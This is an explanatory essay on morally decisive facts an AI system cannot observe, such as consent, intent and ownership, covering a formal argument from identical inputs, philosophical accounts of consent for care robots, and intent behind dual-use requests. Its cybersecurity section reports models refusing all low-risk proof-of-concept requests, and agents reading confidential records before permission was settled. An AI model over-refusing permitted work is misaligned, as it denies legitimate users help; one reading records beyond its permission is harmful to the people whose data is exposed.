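# Morally decisive facts an AI system cannot observe, such as consent, intent and history

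## Facts that decide a moral question but cannot be observed

Whether an act is right often depends on facts nobody can tell from the act alone, such as whether the person affected agreed to it, what someone meant by it, what happened beforehand, and who had the authority to decide. AI systems act on the text, images, sensor readings or records they receive, which often don't establish these facts.

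Suppose a user tells an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to operate software tools) to delete every file older than two years from a shared folder. Everyone in the office saves to that folder through one team account, so the file listing does not show who owns each file. If the old files are the user's own drafts, deleting them is a small favor. But they might be a colleague's only copies of past client work, and deleting them without the colleague's consent would wrong the colleague. The instruction, file names and dates are identical in both cases. These are *observationally equivalent situations*, meaning that they give the system the same input but differ in a hidden fact.

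A *morally decisive fact* is a fact that would change the verdict on an act if it were different and everything else stayed the same, such as ownership in the folder case. A *hidden fact* is a morally decisive fact that the system cannot determine from its inputs. The role of such facts is easy to see in formal models of moral reasoning, because someone has to enter them explicitly. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) describes an agent that knows a person has secretly smoked a cigarette and must decide whether to tell someone else. One rule makes an exception if the owner of the information has explicitly consented. The model is given the ownership of the information and the absence of consent as axioms, and it concludes against telling, whereas an agent working in an office is not given such facts.

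A *principal* is a person or organization on whose behalf the system acts and whose instructions it should weigh. The term comes from the law of agency, and *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Law Institute's definition of a principal as someone who agrees that another shall act on their behalf and under their control. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses the term for the model's users and for the businesses that build products on it. A *third party* is someone affected by the act who is not a principal and is usually absent from the exchange. The user who wants the folder cleared is a principal, and the colleague is a third party.

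### Why these facts stay hidden

Some decisive facts lie in a person's mind. A worried parent and a poisoner can type the same message asking which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas.

Other such facts are past events. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tests office agents on pairs of simulated companies that differ only in the fact that settles whether a request is permissible. In one pair, an employee asks the agent to pay an invoice to a new recipient. The recipient passed a verification check in one company and failed it in the other, but the employee's request gives no sign of this.

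Ownership is hidden for another reason. It is a social or legal relation that depends on agreements and rules between people, not on a file's properties, such as its size or date. Technical access is a poor guide to ownership. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent's ability to delete workspace files does not give it permission to delete them.

Finally, the fact may depend on a person who is absent. In 21 of the 100 tasks in Zhao and Lin's main set, the deciding question is whether the person whose data is at stake has consented, and that person is typically not the one making the request. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) raises the same concern about bystanders who are affected by an agent's actions but have never dealt with the agent. Several of these reasons often apply to a single case. Whether the colleague would mind losing the files depends on what the colleague thinks,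 and perhaps on a conversation from last year, and the colleague is not there to ask.

### Three problems that look similar

Uncertainty about moral principles is a different trouble. Hardly anyone doubts that destroying a colleague's only copies without permission is wrong. To tell the two apart, imagine handing the agent every non-moral fact about the case. If the doubt disappears, a hidden fact was the cause; if it survives, the doubt concerns the principles. Zhao and Lin's results suggest that for ordinary office rules the doubt mostly disappears. In runs where agents had consulted the deciding records before acting, the four strongest models avoided any violation in 97 to 100% of the cases where the request was impermissible. (The agents themselves determined which runs those were, so the figure shows an association only.)

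Poor sensing is also different, because a better instrument fixes it. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, describe a set of photographs that were shrunk to a very small size before people labeled them, which made the task harder and the labels less certain. Restoring the full-size photographs should remove the extra doubt, since the answer was in the scene. A sharper view of the shared folder would not reveal whose files it holds, but a different source, such as one message from the colleague, would help. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) names a related category in machine learning, "mechanism-reducible" uncertainty, which no amount of further data from the usual source removes, though a single sample from elsewhere can.

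A third related problem is failing to notice a relevant fact that is in the input. If the listing had contained a file called "Dana's client archive, do not touch" and the agent had deleted it anyway, the agent would have missed a fact it could see. Closer attention can fix this failure, but it can't supply a fact that is missing from the input. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) measured the failure in six language models that are now well out of date. They wrote 12 new moral scenarios, mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details, and had 586 people compare answers from models, lay people and philosophers in pairs. Three of the models were significantly worse than the lay people at picking out what mattered. One of those three, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was better than the lay people at naming what further information would help, so a model can be good at one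 of these skills and poor at the other.

### The argument from identical inputs

The difficulty with hidden facts can be put as a short argument. Call the hidden fact *f* and the input *o*.

1. The verdict depends on *f*. If the files are the user's, the agent should delete them; if they are the colleague's, it should leave them alone.
2. Two situations give the agent the same input *o* and differ in *f*.
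3. What the agent does depends only on its input, or on its input and chance.
4. So the agent follows the same rule in both situations, and any fixed rule produces the wrong act in one of them.

The knowledge a capable model brings from its training does not answer premise 3, because the training is the same in both situations and so cannot be used to tell them apart. A more intelligent model is a better rule from inputs to acts, but it still gives the parent and the poisoner the same answer when they send the same question about household chemicals. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) makes nearly the same point from a practical angle. It has the model imagine 1,000 users sending that question and concludes that the model's decisions are "more like policies than individual choices."

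Choosing at random does not solve the agent's problem either. If it deletes with probability *q*, independently in each situation, it gets the first situation right with probability *q* and the second with probability 1 − *q*. It therefore gets both right with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most one quarter. Zhao and Lin use this limit to check their benchmark. In 140 of their 142 tasks, across two sets, the initial inputs for the two companies are byte-for-byte identical. A fixed rule based only on the text passes none of those pairs, and guessing passes at most one in four on average. A simple word-based classifier they trained on the text got half of the individual cases right but no complete pairs.

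Real situations rarely come in matched pairs with even odds, so it helps to have a version of the argument with probabilities in it. Let *f* have two values with opposite right acts, and write P(*f* | *o*) for the probability, given the input, that the files are the user's. An agent that deletes errs with probability 1 − P(*f* | *o*). An agent that leaves the files alone errs with probability P(*f* | *o*). One that mixes the two acts has an error rate somewhere between these numbers, because its rate is a weighted average of them. Hence, for every possible rule:

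P(error | *o*) ≥ min{ P(*f* | *o*), 1 − P(*f* | *o*) }

If nine in ten such folders hold only the user's own files, every rule will be wrong on this input at least 10% of the time. Averaging the right-hand side over all inputs gives the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach. Ushio and colleagues trace the formula to work by Cover in 1968. The Bayes error can be very close to zero for recognizing objects in photographs, and they cite an older image model that misclassified 0.05% of test pictures in a two-class task. Such low error rates are a bad guide to how well a classifier can infer hidden facts, because a picture's pixels mostly determine what it shows, while a file listing may give almost no information about who owns the files.

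The argument applies only when no available act is right in both situations. It doesn't apply if the agent can move the files to an archive from which anyone can restore them, and that is good enough for the user. The bound also counts all errors equally, although deleting someone's only copy does far more harm than leaving clutter. An "error" here is an act that is wrong given the full facts, so an agent can make one without deserving blame.

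### What people have that a deployed system lacks

People cannot observe these facts either. They cannot see who owns a folder by looking at it, for example. A human assistant given only the agent's instruction and file listing would face the same limit, because the argument does not depend on the assistant being a machine. If people do better with such cases, it is because they have more information.

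Human assistants usually have more information. One who has worked in the office for three years may remember the colleague assembling those client files, and knows whether this user tends to be careless with other people's things. Institutions also provide job titles, contracts and a records department that keeps track of who owns what. If none of that settles the question, the assistant can phone the colleague.

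A deployed system often starts with a message and a set of tools. Askell and Carlsmith write that a model that comes across apparent fraud in the middle of a task often has limited context, unlike a human employee who finds the same evidence. The model may not know what innocent explanation exists or who is already looking into the matter, and it cannot always check a claim, take time to reflect or consult a trusted colleague. Someone may also have planted the evidence to provoke it. They add that a model's errors can repeat across conversations. This follows from the argument above, because a rule that gives the wrong answer for an input will give it wherever that input turns up, whereas an assistant's wrong guess about one folder is a single mistake.

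Most of this gap comes from how people set systems up, and they can narrow it. In the test environment that Zhang and colleagues built, agents can receive information through memory carried over from before the task, and they can write to a simulated user who replies only when contacted. An agent may even have better access to records than a person does. Zhao and Lin observe that an office agent typically has far broader access than any one requester is entitled to. It is harder to give an agent personal familiarity with the people involved or a way to reach third parties. The simulated user speaks for the principal, so contacting that user doesn't let the agent ask the colleague whose files are at stake.

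### Gathering more input

The other objection is that an agent can gather more information than it starts with. It can open the access log, search old messages or ask. This objection is right in many cases, and the theory supports it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, show two classes of data that overlap when a system measures one feature and separate cleanly once it measures a second. The uncertainty looked irreducible only because the system had measured just the first feature. Whether a fact is hidden also depends on what the agent has checked, so a fact it cannot see now may be known to it a minute later.

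New input replaces *o* with a richer *o*′, and the bound then applies to *o*′. More information lowers this kind of uncertainty on average, but it can raise it in a particular case. Suppose 1,000 folders look alike to an agent, and 900 hold the user's files and 100 a colleague's. If the agent deletes them all, it makes 100 mistakes. Suppose it first checks the access logs and finds that a colleague recently opened 150 of the folders, of which 90 are the colleague's and 60 the user's. If it spares those 150 and deletes the other 850, it makes 70 mistakes, because it spares 60 folders needlessly and deletes 10 wrongly. For the 150 folders, though, the chance of error rises from 10% to 40%. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the same point with a sales prediction, where learning that a property is a Park Avenue penthouse moves the probability of a sale from near zero toward one half.

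The best of the 11 model configurations in Zhao and Lin's benchmark, GPT 6.2 Astra, passed 59.8% of the pairs in the main set. Guessing from the text could pass at most about a quarter, so the excess can only have come from searching the company's records. But searching can itself be impermissible. In 42 of the 100 tasks, a rule restricts what the agent may read. An agent that opens a recipient's confidential bank record before learning that the verification failed has already done wrong, even if it then refuses the payment. Across all the models, premature reads of this kind made up 78.3% of the violations in companies where the request was impermissible.

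The benchmark is also easier than the real world because its records are trustworthy, and in only one of its 100 tasks is the deciding question whether a required fact is unavailable. In nearly all the others, an agent that searches well and in the right order can find out what it needs to know. It may also be able to find out whose files the colleague's were, if someone wrote that down. But it usually can't find out the purpose behind a question about household chemicals. The sender can state a purpose, and the statement becomes part of *o*′, but the poisoner can write the same statement as the parent.

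## Consent and robots that touch people

A nurse who wipes a patient's forearm with a damp cloth is doing something ordinary and helpful if the patient has agreed to it, but otherwise the law may treat the wipe as battery. A robot doing the same task can detect only the position of the arm, the pressure on the cloth and perhaps a spoken "yes". Philosophers disagree about whether any of these could be consent itself or only a sign of it.

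### How consent changes an act

By default, people have duties not to enter each other's homes, take each other's things or touch each other's bodies. The person who holds the matching right can cancel the duty by consenting, which turns an intruder into a dinner guest or a theft into a gift. Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, compares this power to magic because a person can use it just by deciding to. She takes the power to be part of what it means to be an autonomous person.

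Consent usually makes an act right. Sometimes it gives only what Hurd calls a "stained permission", where the act is still wrong in some way but nobody, including the person who agreed, has a right that the actor refrain. If a patient tells a hurried nurse not to bother being gentle, rough washing is still poor care, but the patient could hardly call it a violation.

Consent is the morally decisive fact when the only open question is whether the person affected allows the act. Washing an adult is normally such a case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, it is impermissible to intervene substantially in a competent adult's body without valid consent, even if the intervention would help her and her doctors recommend it, unless others are in serious danger. In some other cases, consent is not decisive. Bolinger (2019), in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*,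 notes that someone may take another person's mug without asking if a life depends on it and the owner would barely mind.

### Three accounts of what consent is

On the mental account, consent is an attitude. For Hurd, that attitude is an intention, and the patient must intend the very thing that would make the nurse guilty if the patient had not agreed. In *The Ontology of Consent*, Alexander (2014) instead describes consent as waiving one's objection to the act, and treats words and gestures as evidence of the waiver. The best argument for the mental account is that consent gets its force from a person's right to decide, so the decision alone should be enough.

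The account also covers mistakes about consent. *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?* (Hurd, 2005) discusses *O'Brien v. Cunard Steamship Co.*, an 1891 Massachusetts case. A woman joined a line of newly arrived immigrants who were getting smallpox vaccinations, and held out her arm without realizing that the doctor was about to inject her. Hurd concludes that the doctor violated her rights, because that depends on her state of mind and she never chose the injection. But Hurd thinks he should be excused, because nothing he could see gave him reasonable grounds to doubt her consent.

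The communicative account treats consent as a public act. The main argument for it comes from Tom Dougherty's 2015 essay *Yes Means Yes*, which Philosophical Disquisitions' *Why Communication is Needed for Consent* (2016) reconstructs. In the example, Paula and Tim agree that he can use her car while she is away and that he will water her plants. Tim's promise doesn't exist until he has made it to Paula, and it would be odd if her permission could take effect silently in her head. Promises are useful because people can rely on them, which requires both sides to know about the promise and to know that the other knows. Consent lets people use each other's property and touch each other's bodies safely, so it seems to need the same shared knowledge, and communication is the dependable way to create it. Ordinary speech gives this some support, because it sounds strange to say "I consented to the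 operation, but I didn't tell anyone". Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), which makes this point, adds that most jurisdictions define legal consent as a mental state.

The argument shows that communication is the normal route to consent, but not that it is strictly necessary. As Philosophical Disquisitions concedes, two people can come to share knowledge through long custom without communicating. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, reject the analogy between promises and consent, because they agree with Dougherty about promises but think he is wrong about consent.

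Dougherty himself holds that a person consents only by both intending to and expressing that intention. On this account, the woman in the vaccination line did not consent, because she made the gesture without making the choice, and a silent wish doesn't license anyone to act, because it is never expressed. Medical practice is similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that medicine seems to require some outward expression, which can be as slight as not protesting when a nurse approaches with a syringe, and that the patient must also understand and choose freely.

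Critics of the combined account say that it groups together very different people. On this account, someone who goes ahead without a word from a shy partner, correctly believing the partner is willing, acts without consent, and so does someone who knowingly acts against a partner's will. Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, replies that both act impermissibly but the second does something far worse, and that the law could define two separate offenses. Keiser (2022), in *The Case for Consent Pluralism*, thinks that acting against a person's wishes is a fundamentally different wrong from acting without enough evidence of them, which exposes the person to a risk even if all goes well. Keiser's distinction seems the most useful for thinking about machines. A company whose robot wipes patients' arms without checking whether they are willing has put them at risk, even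 if every one of them turns out to be happy with the wipe.

The accounts differ on whether a robot could ever observe consent. If consent is an attitude, a robot can never observe it, however good the evidence. If it is purely a public act, a clear recording could capture it. But Bolinger notes that most communicative accounts count a behavior as consent only if the person intended it to convey permission, which no recording can prove. On the combined account, a robot can never fully establish that consent is present, though it can sometimes establish that consent is absent because nobody has expressed any.

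### What a spoken yes leaves open

A patient can say yes and mean it without giving valid consent. Consent is valid only if the patient is competent, informed and free from pressure, if it covers the act in question, and if the patient has not withdrawn it.

A child, a drunk person or someone with severe confusion can say yes without being able to consent. Hurd proposes that a person is too impaired to consent in exactly the conditions that would excuse the same person from blame for a crime, such as youth, insanity or involuntary intoxication. Hurd expects resistance because people are tempted to require more competence of those who give up their rights than of those who invade the rights of others. Whichever test is right, a microphone picks up the same word from a patient who has weighed the question and from one who says yes to everything.

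A robot can only partly observe whether a patient's consent is informed. It can log what it told her, but the log doesn't show what she understood, and philosophers dispute whether consent requires understanding or only a fair chance to understand. It is also unclear what she needs to know. One legal standard, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the individual standard, requires telling each patient what that particular patient would find pertinent. A patient who accepts a washing robot might refuse if she knew its camera was recording.

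Pressure to accept a robot's touch often comes from somewhere other than the robot. Dougherty argues in *Why does duress undermine consent?* that consent is normally invalid when a person gives it because someone has attached a penalty to refusal and the person has a legitimate complaint about that penalty. For example, a nursing home resident might say yes because an aide once told her that people who send the robot away get their lunch last. The aide may have said this weeks earlier, when the robot was in another room and could not hear it.

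The scope of consent is the set of acts it permits. *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent* (Ichikawa, 2022) reviews a book by Dougherty on how to determine that scope. The words people use are often a poor guide to it. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019) describes a maître d' who steps up to a guest and says "may I?" The guest extends his arms and the maître d' takes his coat. Neither mentioned a coat, yet both would know that a pat-down went beyond the guest's consent.

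People can also take consent back. A competent patient's refusal stands even if she has agreed to the same treatment many times before, so a recorded yes shows only that she agreed at the time. On the mental account, she can withdraw consent without any outward sign. Sarathy and colleagues add that people's responses often fall between granting and refusing consent. A diner who covers his glass and says "not yet" is postponing the decision, and a robot that recorded this as a refusal would never offer him wine again.

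*Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) gives a longer list of criteria for software agents and robots to meet. Consent should be visible and free, and the person should be mentally fit, attentive, correctly informed and old enough under the relevant rules. The party asking should not dominate or mislead the person. A clear yes satisfies only the visibility criterion by itself, though age may be on file. The care company and its engineers can check the criteria about the asking party, for example by reading the robot's script to see whether it misleads patients.

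### Who bears the cost of a mistake

Bolinger starts with a problem that hidden attitudes cause for well-meaning people. Arnold wants Beth, a conscientious surgeon, to perform an operation he doesn't strictly need. If her permission depends on his state of mind, then even after he signs every form, she might seriously wrong him by operating, and might also owe him compensation. She could reasonably decline, and Arnold would lose an operation he wants, even though the power to consent is supposed to serve his autonomy.

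Her solution is for a community to settle on behaviors that give permission whatever the person privately intends. In outline, B has A's permission if either of these holds:

1. A really consents, on whichever account of consent is correct.
2. A communicates consent and does not cancel it, and B has no evidence that defeats the signal.

The second clause moves the risk from B to A. Someone who tells a flatmate to feel free to borrow the car can't complain afterward that the flatmate took it, even if the offer was absentminded. Moving the risk is fair only under two conditions. *Publicity* requires that most people in the community know what the behavior conveys and can expect others to know. *Burdens* requires that people can generally avoid the behavior without undue burden. Not fighting back can't count as consent to sex, because fighting back is difficult and dangerous. The behavior must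 be easier to avoid when the act is more serious.

If Bolinger is right, the argument from identical inputs is weaker. Beth receives the same signed form whether or not Arnold means it, but the verdict is also the same, so his private attitude is no longer morally decisive. Other hidden facts can still be decisive, as in Bolinger's case of a nurse who hands a doctor a consent form and says he saw the patient sign it. There has been a mix-up, and the patient never signed. The doctor is blameless but still wrongs the patient, because the patient did nothing to cause the error. A robot that finds the word "consented" in a care record is in much the same position. Bolinger also sets aside most questions of competence and information, so her convention does not settle whether Arnold understood the form.

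People who don't know a convention can signal consent by accident. In Bolinger's example, Adele wanders into a silent auction and raises her hand in a way that counts as a bid. Bolinger says the auctioneer may record the bid unless he can tell that Adele doesn't understand, because nobody could rely on the signal if any stranger's ignorance could void it. A stranger can also learn the local signals, announce that she doesn't know them, stay home or accept the consequences. Bolinger admits that announcing ignorance can attract people who exploit it. She also thinks a new minority group has a claim to accommodation that a lone visitor lacks.

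The woman in the vaccination line is a harder case than Adele. Holding out an arm may have been a clear signal to the doctor, but the people in line had only just arrived, and it is doubtful that most of them knew what it meant. The publicity condition is therefore probably not met, and if so, she gave no permission. Hurd reaches the same conclusion.

For a person with advanced dementia, the justification fails more completely. She can't learn the convention, may not realize that there is anything to announce, and can't stay away from her own bathroom. She could not reasonably have prevented the mistake, so it is unfair to make her bear the consequences. Bolinger's clause about defeating evidence would protect her if the people running the robot know about her condition, as a nursing home normally would, but a robot she encounters in a shop probably wouldn't have that information.

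People also lack settled conventions for signaling consent to robots. On Bolinger's model, a behavior acquires its meaning as people repeatedly respond to it in a certain way and the interactions go well. Most people have had little practice with machines that wash or lift them. An arm stretched toward such a machine could be an invitation, curiosity or an attempt to push it away. Until habits form, few gestures toward a robot will meet the publicity requirement, and plain words are a safer signal.

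### From clearing plates to wiping arms

Sarathy and colleagues distinguish four main forms of consent. They borrow these categories from the law of intentional torts, which covers wrongs such as battery and trespass.

| Form | The person | The actor | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | Is willing | Learns this from words or conduct | A diner tells the waiter to take the plate |
| Apparent | Is not willing, or has not thought about it | Reasonably believes the person is willing | A nurse takes the blood pressure of a first-time patient who dislikes touch |
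| Presumed | Has not consented | Knows this, but reasonably believes the person would agree if asked | A bystander pushes a child out of the way of a car |
| Constructive | May openly object | Relies on what a reasonable person would accept | A police officer keeps a driver waiting at an accident scene |

Consent can be reluctant, as when a taxi passenger says nothing while the driver takes a route that brings back a trauma. Her silence may be enough legally, but a decent driver who noticed her face would offer another route.

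The main example is a robot waiter deciding whether to clear a plate. Diners seldom ask for this aloud. Instead, they lay the knife and fork a certain way, push the plate forward or lean back as the waiter comes over, and some haven't thought about it until the plate is already moving. A diner can also put the cutlery in the "finished" position by accident and still intend to eat. Two diners with identical plates and cutlery are then in observationally equivalent situations, at least until one of them reaches for the fork, but the robot has actual consent from one and at most apparent consent from the other. This hardly matters with a plate, because the robot can put it back, but it can't undo touching someone.

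Sarathy and colleagues suggest programming such a robot with rules that link each cue to a permitted behavior. They define actual consent as a state of mind, so by their own definitions these rules respond to evidence of consent and will sometimes permit a behavior when consent is absent. They also suggest giving robots a way to suppress even reflex-like movements when someone's consent changes, which suits touch better because a robot could then stop in the middle of a wipe. The paper is a research agenda and tests neither idea.

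Singh points out that most of the literature on consent is about judging after the fact, as a court does, whether a violation took place. A robot has to decide beforehand whether it needs consent and whether it has it. Singh harshly criticizes the usual software method of displaying terms and a button, which people press because the terms are complicated and they can't negotiate. A robot that washes undressed people would have the same defect if it relied on a tap-to-agree screen.

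Researchers testing robots that touch people have mostly studied how the touch feels. In the best-known nursing study, *Touched by a robot* (2011), Chen, King and colleagues had a robotic nurse wipe the forearms of 56 people. They split the participants into four groups of 14, varying whether the robot announced its purpose before or after the touch and whether the stated purpose was to clean the arm or to give comfort. They measured changes in skin conductance, a sign of arousal, and collected participants' opinions.

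Chen and colleagues found that people on average responded favorably to the robot's first touch but, to the researchers' surprise, less favorably when it warned them first. Leaving out the warning to make people more comfortable would undermine consent, because the warning gives them a chance to move their arm away. The robot announced the touch without asking permission, so the experiment doesn't show whether people mind being asked. Each group also had only 14 people, who had come to take part in a study, so the results are weak evidence for setting rules about patients.

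*Hey, robot! An investigation of getting robot's attention through touch* (2022) notes that people liked a robot's cleaning touch better than its comforting one, even though it touched the arm in both conditions. This fits the idea that people consent to an act under a description. A patient who agrees to be washed has not thereby agreed to have her arm stroked to soothe her, although a force sensor might register no difference.

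The same review describes later experiments that measured arousal or had people watch videos and rate the touch. In one, viewers saw a hand touched by a human hand, a small robot's hand, a mannequin's arm or a plastic tube. They rated strokes of about 3 centimeters per second as the most pleasant, and rated the robot's touch no more pleasant than the tube's. Pleasantness is weak evidence of consent. Most people who get a vaccination have agreed to it even though it hurts, and a stranger's gentle stroke may be a serious wrong.

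### A patient who agreed yesterday and pulls away today

Suppose a care robot asks a woman with dementia whether it can wash her, and she says yes. The next day it starts washing her arm and she pulls away. She may want it to stop, or she may still be content to have a wash but have pulled away because the water is cold, her shoulder hurts or the contact startled her. The movement could be the same in each case. She also may not have understood the question the day before.

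On the mental account, consent depends on her attitude now, and her agreement yesterday is evidence only of her attitude then. If she has changed her mind, she no longer consents, and this would be true even if she had kept still. If she only flinched at the cold and still wants the wash, carrying on would not wrong her. The people who programmed the robot to carry on would still be culpable, for the reason Hurd gives about a man who goes ahead knowing that his partner may be unwilling. If her dementia has left her unable to make a meaningful choice about washing, she has not validly consented on either day.

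The communicative account starts with what she said. A yes to "may I wash you?" most naturally covers one wash, so the robot would need a new yes this morning. But suppose she had agreed to a wash every day this week. Dougherty's comparison with promises suggests that withdrawing consent also requires communication, and Philosophical Disquisitions endorses this. This is uncomfortable if she is losing her words, because her permission might stand when she no longer wants the wash and can't say so. A defender can answer that pulling away is a communication. That seems right if she means it as a refusal but doubtful if it is a reflex, so the account still depends on her state of mind.

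On the combined account, the robot may continue only if she still has the attitude and her expression of it still stands. This makes consent easier to lose than on the other two accounts, and it protects her both when she silently changes her mind and when she signals a refusal she can't explain.

Bolinger's convention gives the most direct guidance. When a mistake would be serious and would fall mostly on the other person, the actor must either assume that consent is absent or get better evidence. Whatever her yes yesterday conveyed, the robot now has evidence against consent, so it should take the cloth off her arm. The three accounts of consent also support stopping, at least for the moment. They disagree about whether a robot that kept wiping would have wronged her or only risked wronging her.

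A robot can stop washing a patient for a minute with little harm, but if she pulls away every morning, someone has to decide whether she goes unwashed. If she lacks the capacity to decide, the decision usually follows an advance directive, a document she wrote while competent, or falls to a proxy such as a daughter. Even then, her resistance may still matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a "no" to an intervention in the body often counts even from someone who could not give a valid "yes". A care company therefore should not treat a dementia diagnosis as a reason for its robots to ignore patients who pull away.

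The daughter might argue for presumed consent, saying that her mother would have agreed to the wash if she could think about it. Most people would agree, and that is a fair reason to presume consent unless something suggests that this patient is different. Pulling away every morning might suggest that she is, depending partly on how she felt, when she was well, about strangers or machines handling her body. Her daughter may remember that, but the robot can't learn it from how she moves her arm.

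## The intent behind a request

Whether a robot should wash a patient depends on whether the patient consents. When a language model answers questions, the deciding fact is more often the asker's intent. For example, a parent and a poisoner might send the same question about household chemicals.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person's intentions can make an act wrong. The dispute is mostly about people judging their own acts, so someone deciding whether to help another person can avoid much of it.

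### Intention, motive and side effects

Suppose a doctor injects a dying patient with a strong painkiller. Her *intention* is to relieve his pain. Her *motive*, the further reason she wants to relieve it, may be compassion or the hope that his family will praise her. His confusion is a *foreseen side effect* if she knows the drug will cause it but has no use for it. People might still say that she confused him intentionally, meaning only that she knew what she was doing. In his half of *Intention and Permissibility* (2000, with Dancy), T. M. Scanlon separates this wide sense of intention from the narrower one in dispute, which covers only what the agent counts as a reason for acting.

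According to the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers trace to Thomas Aquinas, it is sometimes permissible to cause a serious harm as a side effect of doing good, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a traditional version with four conditions:

1. The act is good, or at least neutral, in itself.
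2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. The reason for allowing the bad effect is serious enough.

The usual illustration of the doctrine of double effect is a pair of bomber pilots. One attacks a weapons factory, knowing that the blast will kill civilians nearby. The other attacks civilians to frighten their country into surrender. Many people think only the attack on the factory is permissible, even if the death tolls are equal. The doctrine does not excuse every side effect. A doctor could not justify treating kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine by saying she only wanted to stop the pain.

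Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Self-Defense* (1991), calls it "a very odd idea" that intentions help to determine what someone may do. She imagines a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a town that contains both a munitions factory and a children's hospital. She thinks it would be absurd to reply that this depends on which of the two he would be aiming to destroy, as if he could find the answer by examining his own intentions. In her other example, Alfred wants his wife dead and buys what he thinks is poison, but it is actually the only cure for her illness. Thomson thinks that surely Alfred may give it to her, because she needs it to live. She concludes that his intention puts him at fault without making the act impermissible.

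In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon largely agrees, calling the appeal of double effect illusory, and tries to explain why the doctrine seems right. In war, destroying a weapons factory can justify some civilian deaths, but frightening the public cannot. The terror raid is wrong because it lacks a justification, whatever the pilot is thinking. A critic looking back would naturally describe the pilot's fault in terms of his reasons, and could easily conclude that those reasons made the act wrong.

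Scanlon does think intention sometimes matters. If a man tells a friend his election strategy, it would be wrong for her to keep listening while she secretly plans to run against him. But he thinks this is wrong because she lets the man talk on a false assumption, so her intention matters only indirectly.

Neither side has settled the matter. People in tempting situations sometimes need to examine their own motives. For example, a pilot who wants revenge may decide too quickly that a factory is important. Defenders of the doctrine have to say when a harm is so close to the chosen means that the agent must intend it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no clear solution. Scanlon himself doubts that anyone has shown that intention never makes an act wrong.

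### Why a helper's case is different

Thomson's pilot asks about his own intentions, but a helper has to consider someone else's, which affect what will happen after the help is given. According to *intention and impermissibility* (2007), a blog discussion of Scanlon's view, Scanlon accepts that intentions can have "predictive significance" because they can change the expected consequences of an act.

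Suppose Alfred buys his bottle from a pharmacist who knows he plans to poison his wife. If the bottle holds the cure, selling it will save her. If it holds a real poison, the pharmacist must not sell it to Alfred, though she could sell the same bottle to a farmer with rats in the barn. Alfred's intention is equally bad in both cases, but it rules out the sale only when it is likely to get someone killed. Thomson and a defender of double effect could accept this equally easily.

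Strictly speaking, the morally decisive fact is what the requester will do with the help. Intent is usually the best guide to that, but an imperfect one. A would-be poisoner may lose his nerve, and an honest chemist may leave her notes where someone else finds them.

A helper is usually less responsible for a harm than the person who carries it out. Askell and Carlsmith compare a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar, and consider the first more culpable. They add that people who lie to get help take on at least part of the responsibility for what follows. The victim's loss is the same however the blame is divided, so a helper still has reason to consider how the help will be used.

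### Defenders and attackers who send the same words

A request is *dual-use* if the same answer could serve either a legitimate purpose or a harmful one. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of models that refuse to help people get around unjust rules, counts knowledge as dual-use if someone could take it from a helpful answer and use it to cause harm in a completely different context. Knowing how to defeat alarms or forge identity papers meets this test.

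In cybersecurity, a programmer who maintains software may ask for a *proof of concept*, a small demonstration that a reported flaw is real, so she can check her repair. An attacker may ask for the same demonstration as a first step toward a break-in. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) built 430 tasks from known flaws. For each flaw, they asked ten models for an analysis, a proof of concept and a working attack. They counted every analysis as safe and every working attack as risky. For the proofs of concept, three security experts rated how much work an attacker would still have to do.

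Five of the seven closed models refused every request for a proof of concept, including 157 that the experts rated as lower risk. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download, refused almost nothing. No model distinguished well between lower-risk and higher-risk requests. Refusal rates were at most 9 percentage points higher for the higher-risk requests, and Claude Opus 4.8 refused the lower-risk ones more often (93% against 76%). Nearly all of the closed models' refusals came from filters that the providers run around the models, so these figures are mainly evidence about the filters.

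A stated purpose is weak evidence of intent because an attacker can give the same purpose as a defender, and a poisoner the same purpose as a parent. If malicious and legitimate users are about equally likely to state a given purpose, it should hardly change a system's estimate of who is asking. Saebo and colleagues added short statements of a legitimate purpose to 50 of their tasks and tested five models. Three models changed little, one became less willing to help with safe requests, and another became more willing to help with risky ones.

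A true statement can still mislead about intent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortionist who broke into and extorted two companies, and who claimed to have also collected legitimate rewards from them for reporting security flaws. If the claim was accurate, the attacker could truthfully say they had done paid security research.

A stated bad purpose is much stronger evidence of intent than a stated good one, because people have little reason to invent a bad one. Askell and Carlsmith want a model to explain how to whittle a knife, but not to a user who says he wants to kill his sister with it. The model may also stay wary for the rest of the conversation, even if he says he was joking.

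### Treating a reply as a policy

Askell and Carlsmith want a model to imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and find the one response that works best across the whole group. They think some tasks are so dangerous that the model should decline them even if only one user in a thousand, or one in a million, could use them to harm others. Other tasks are fine even if most senders mean harm, because the harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large.

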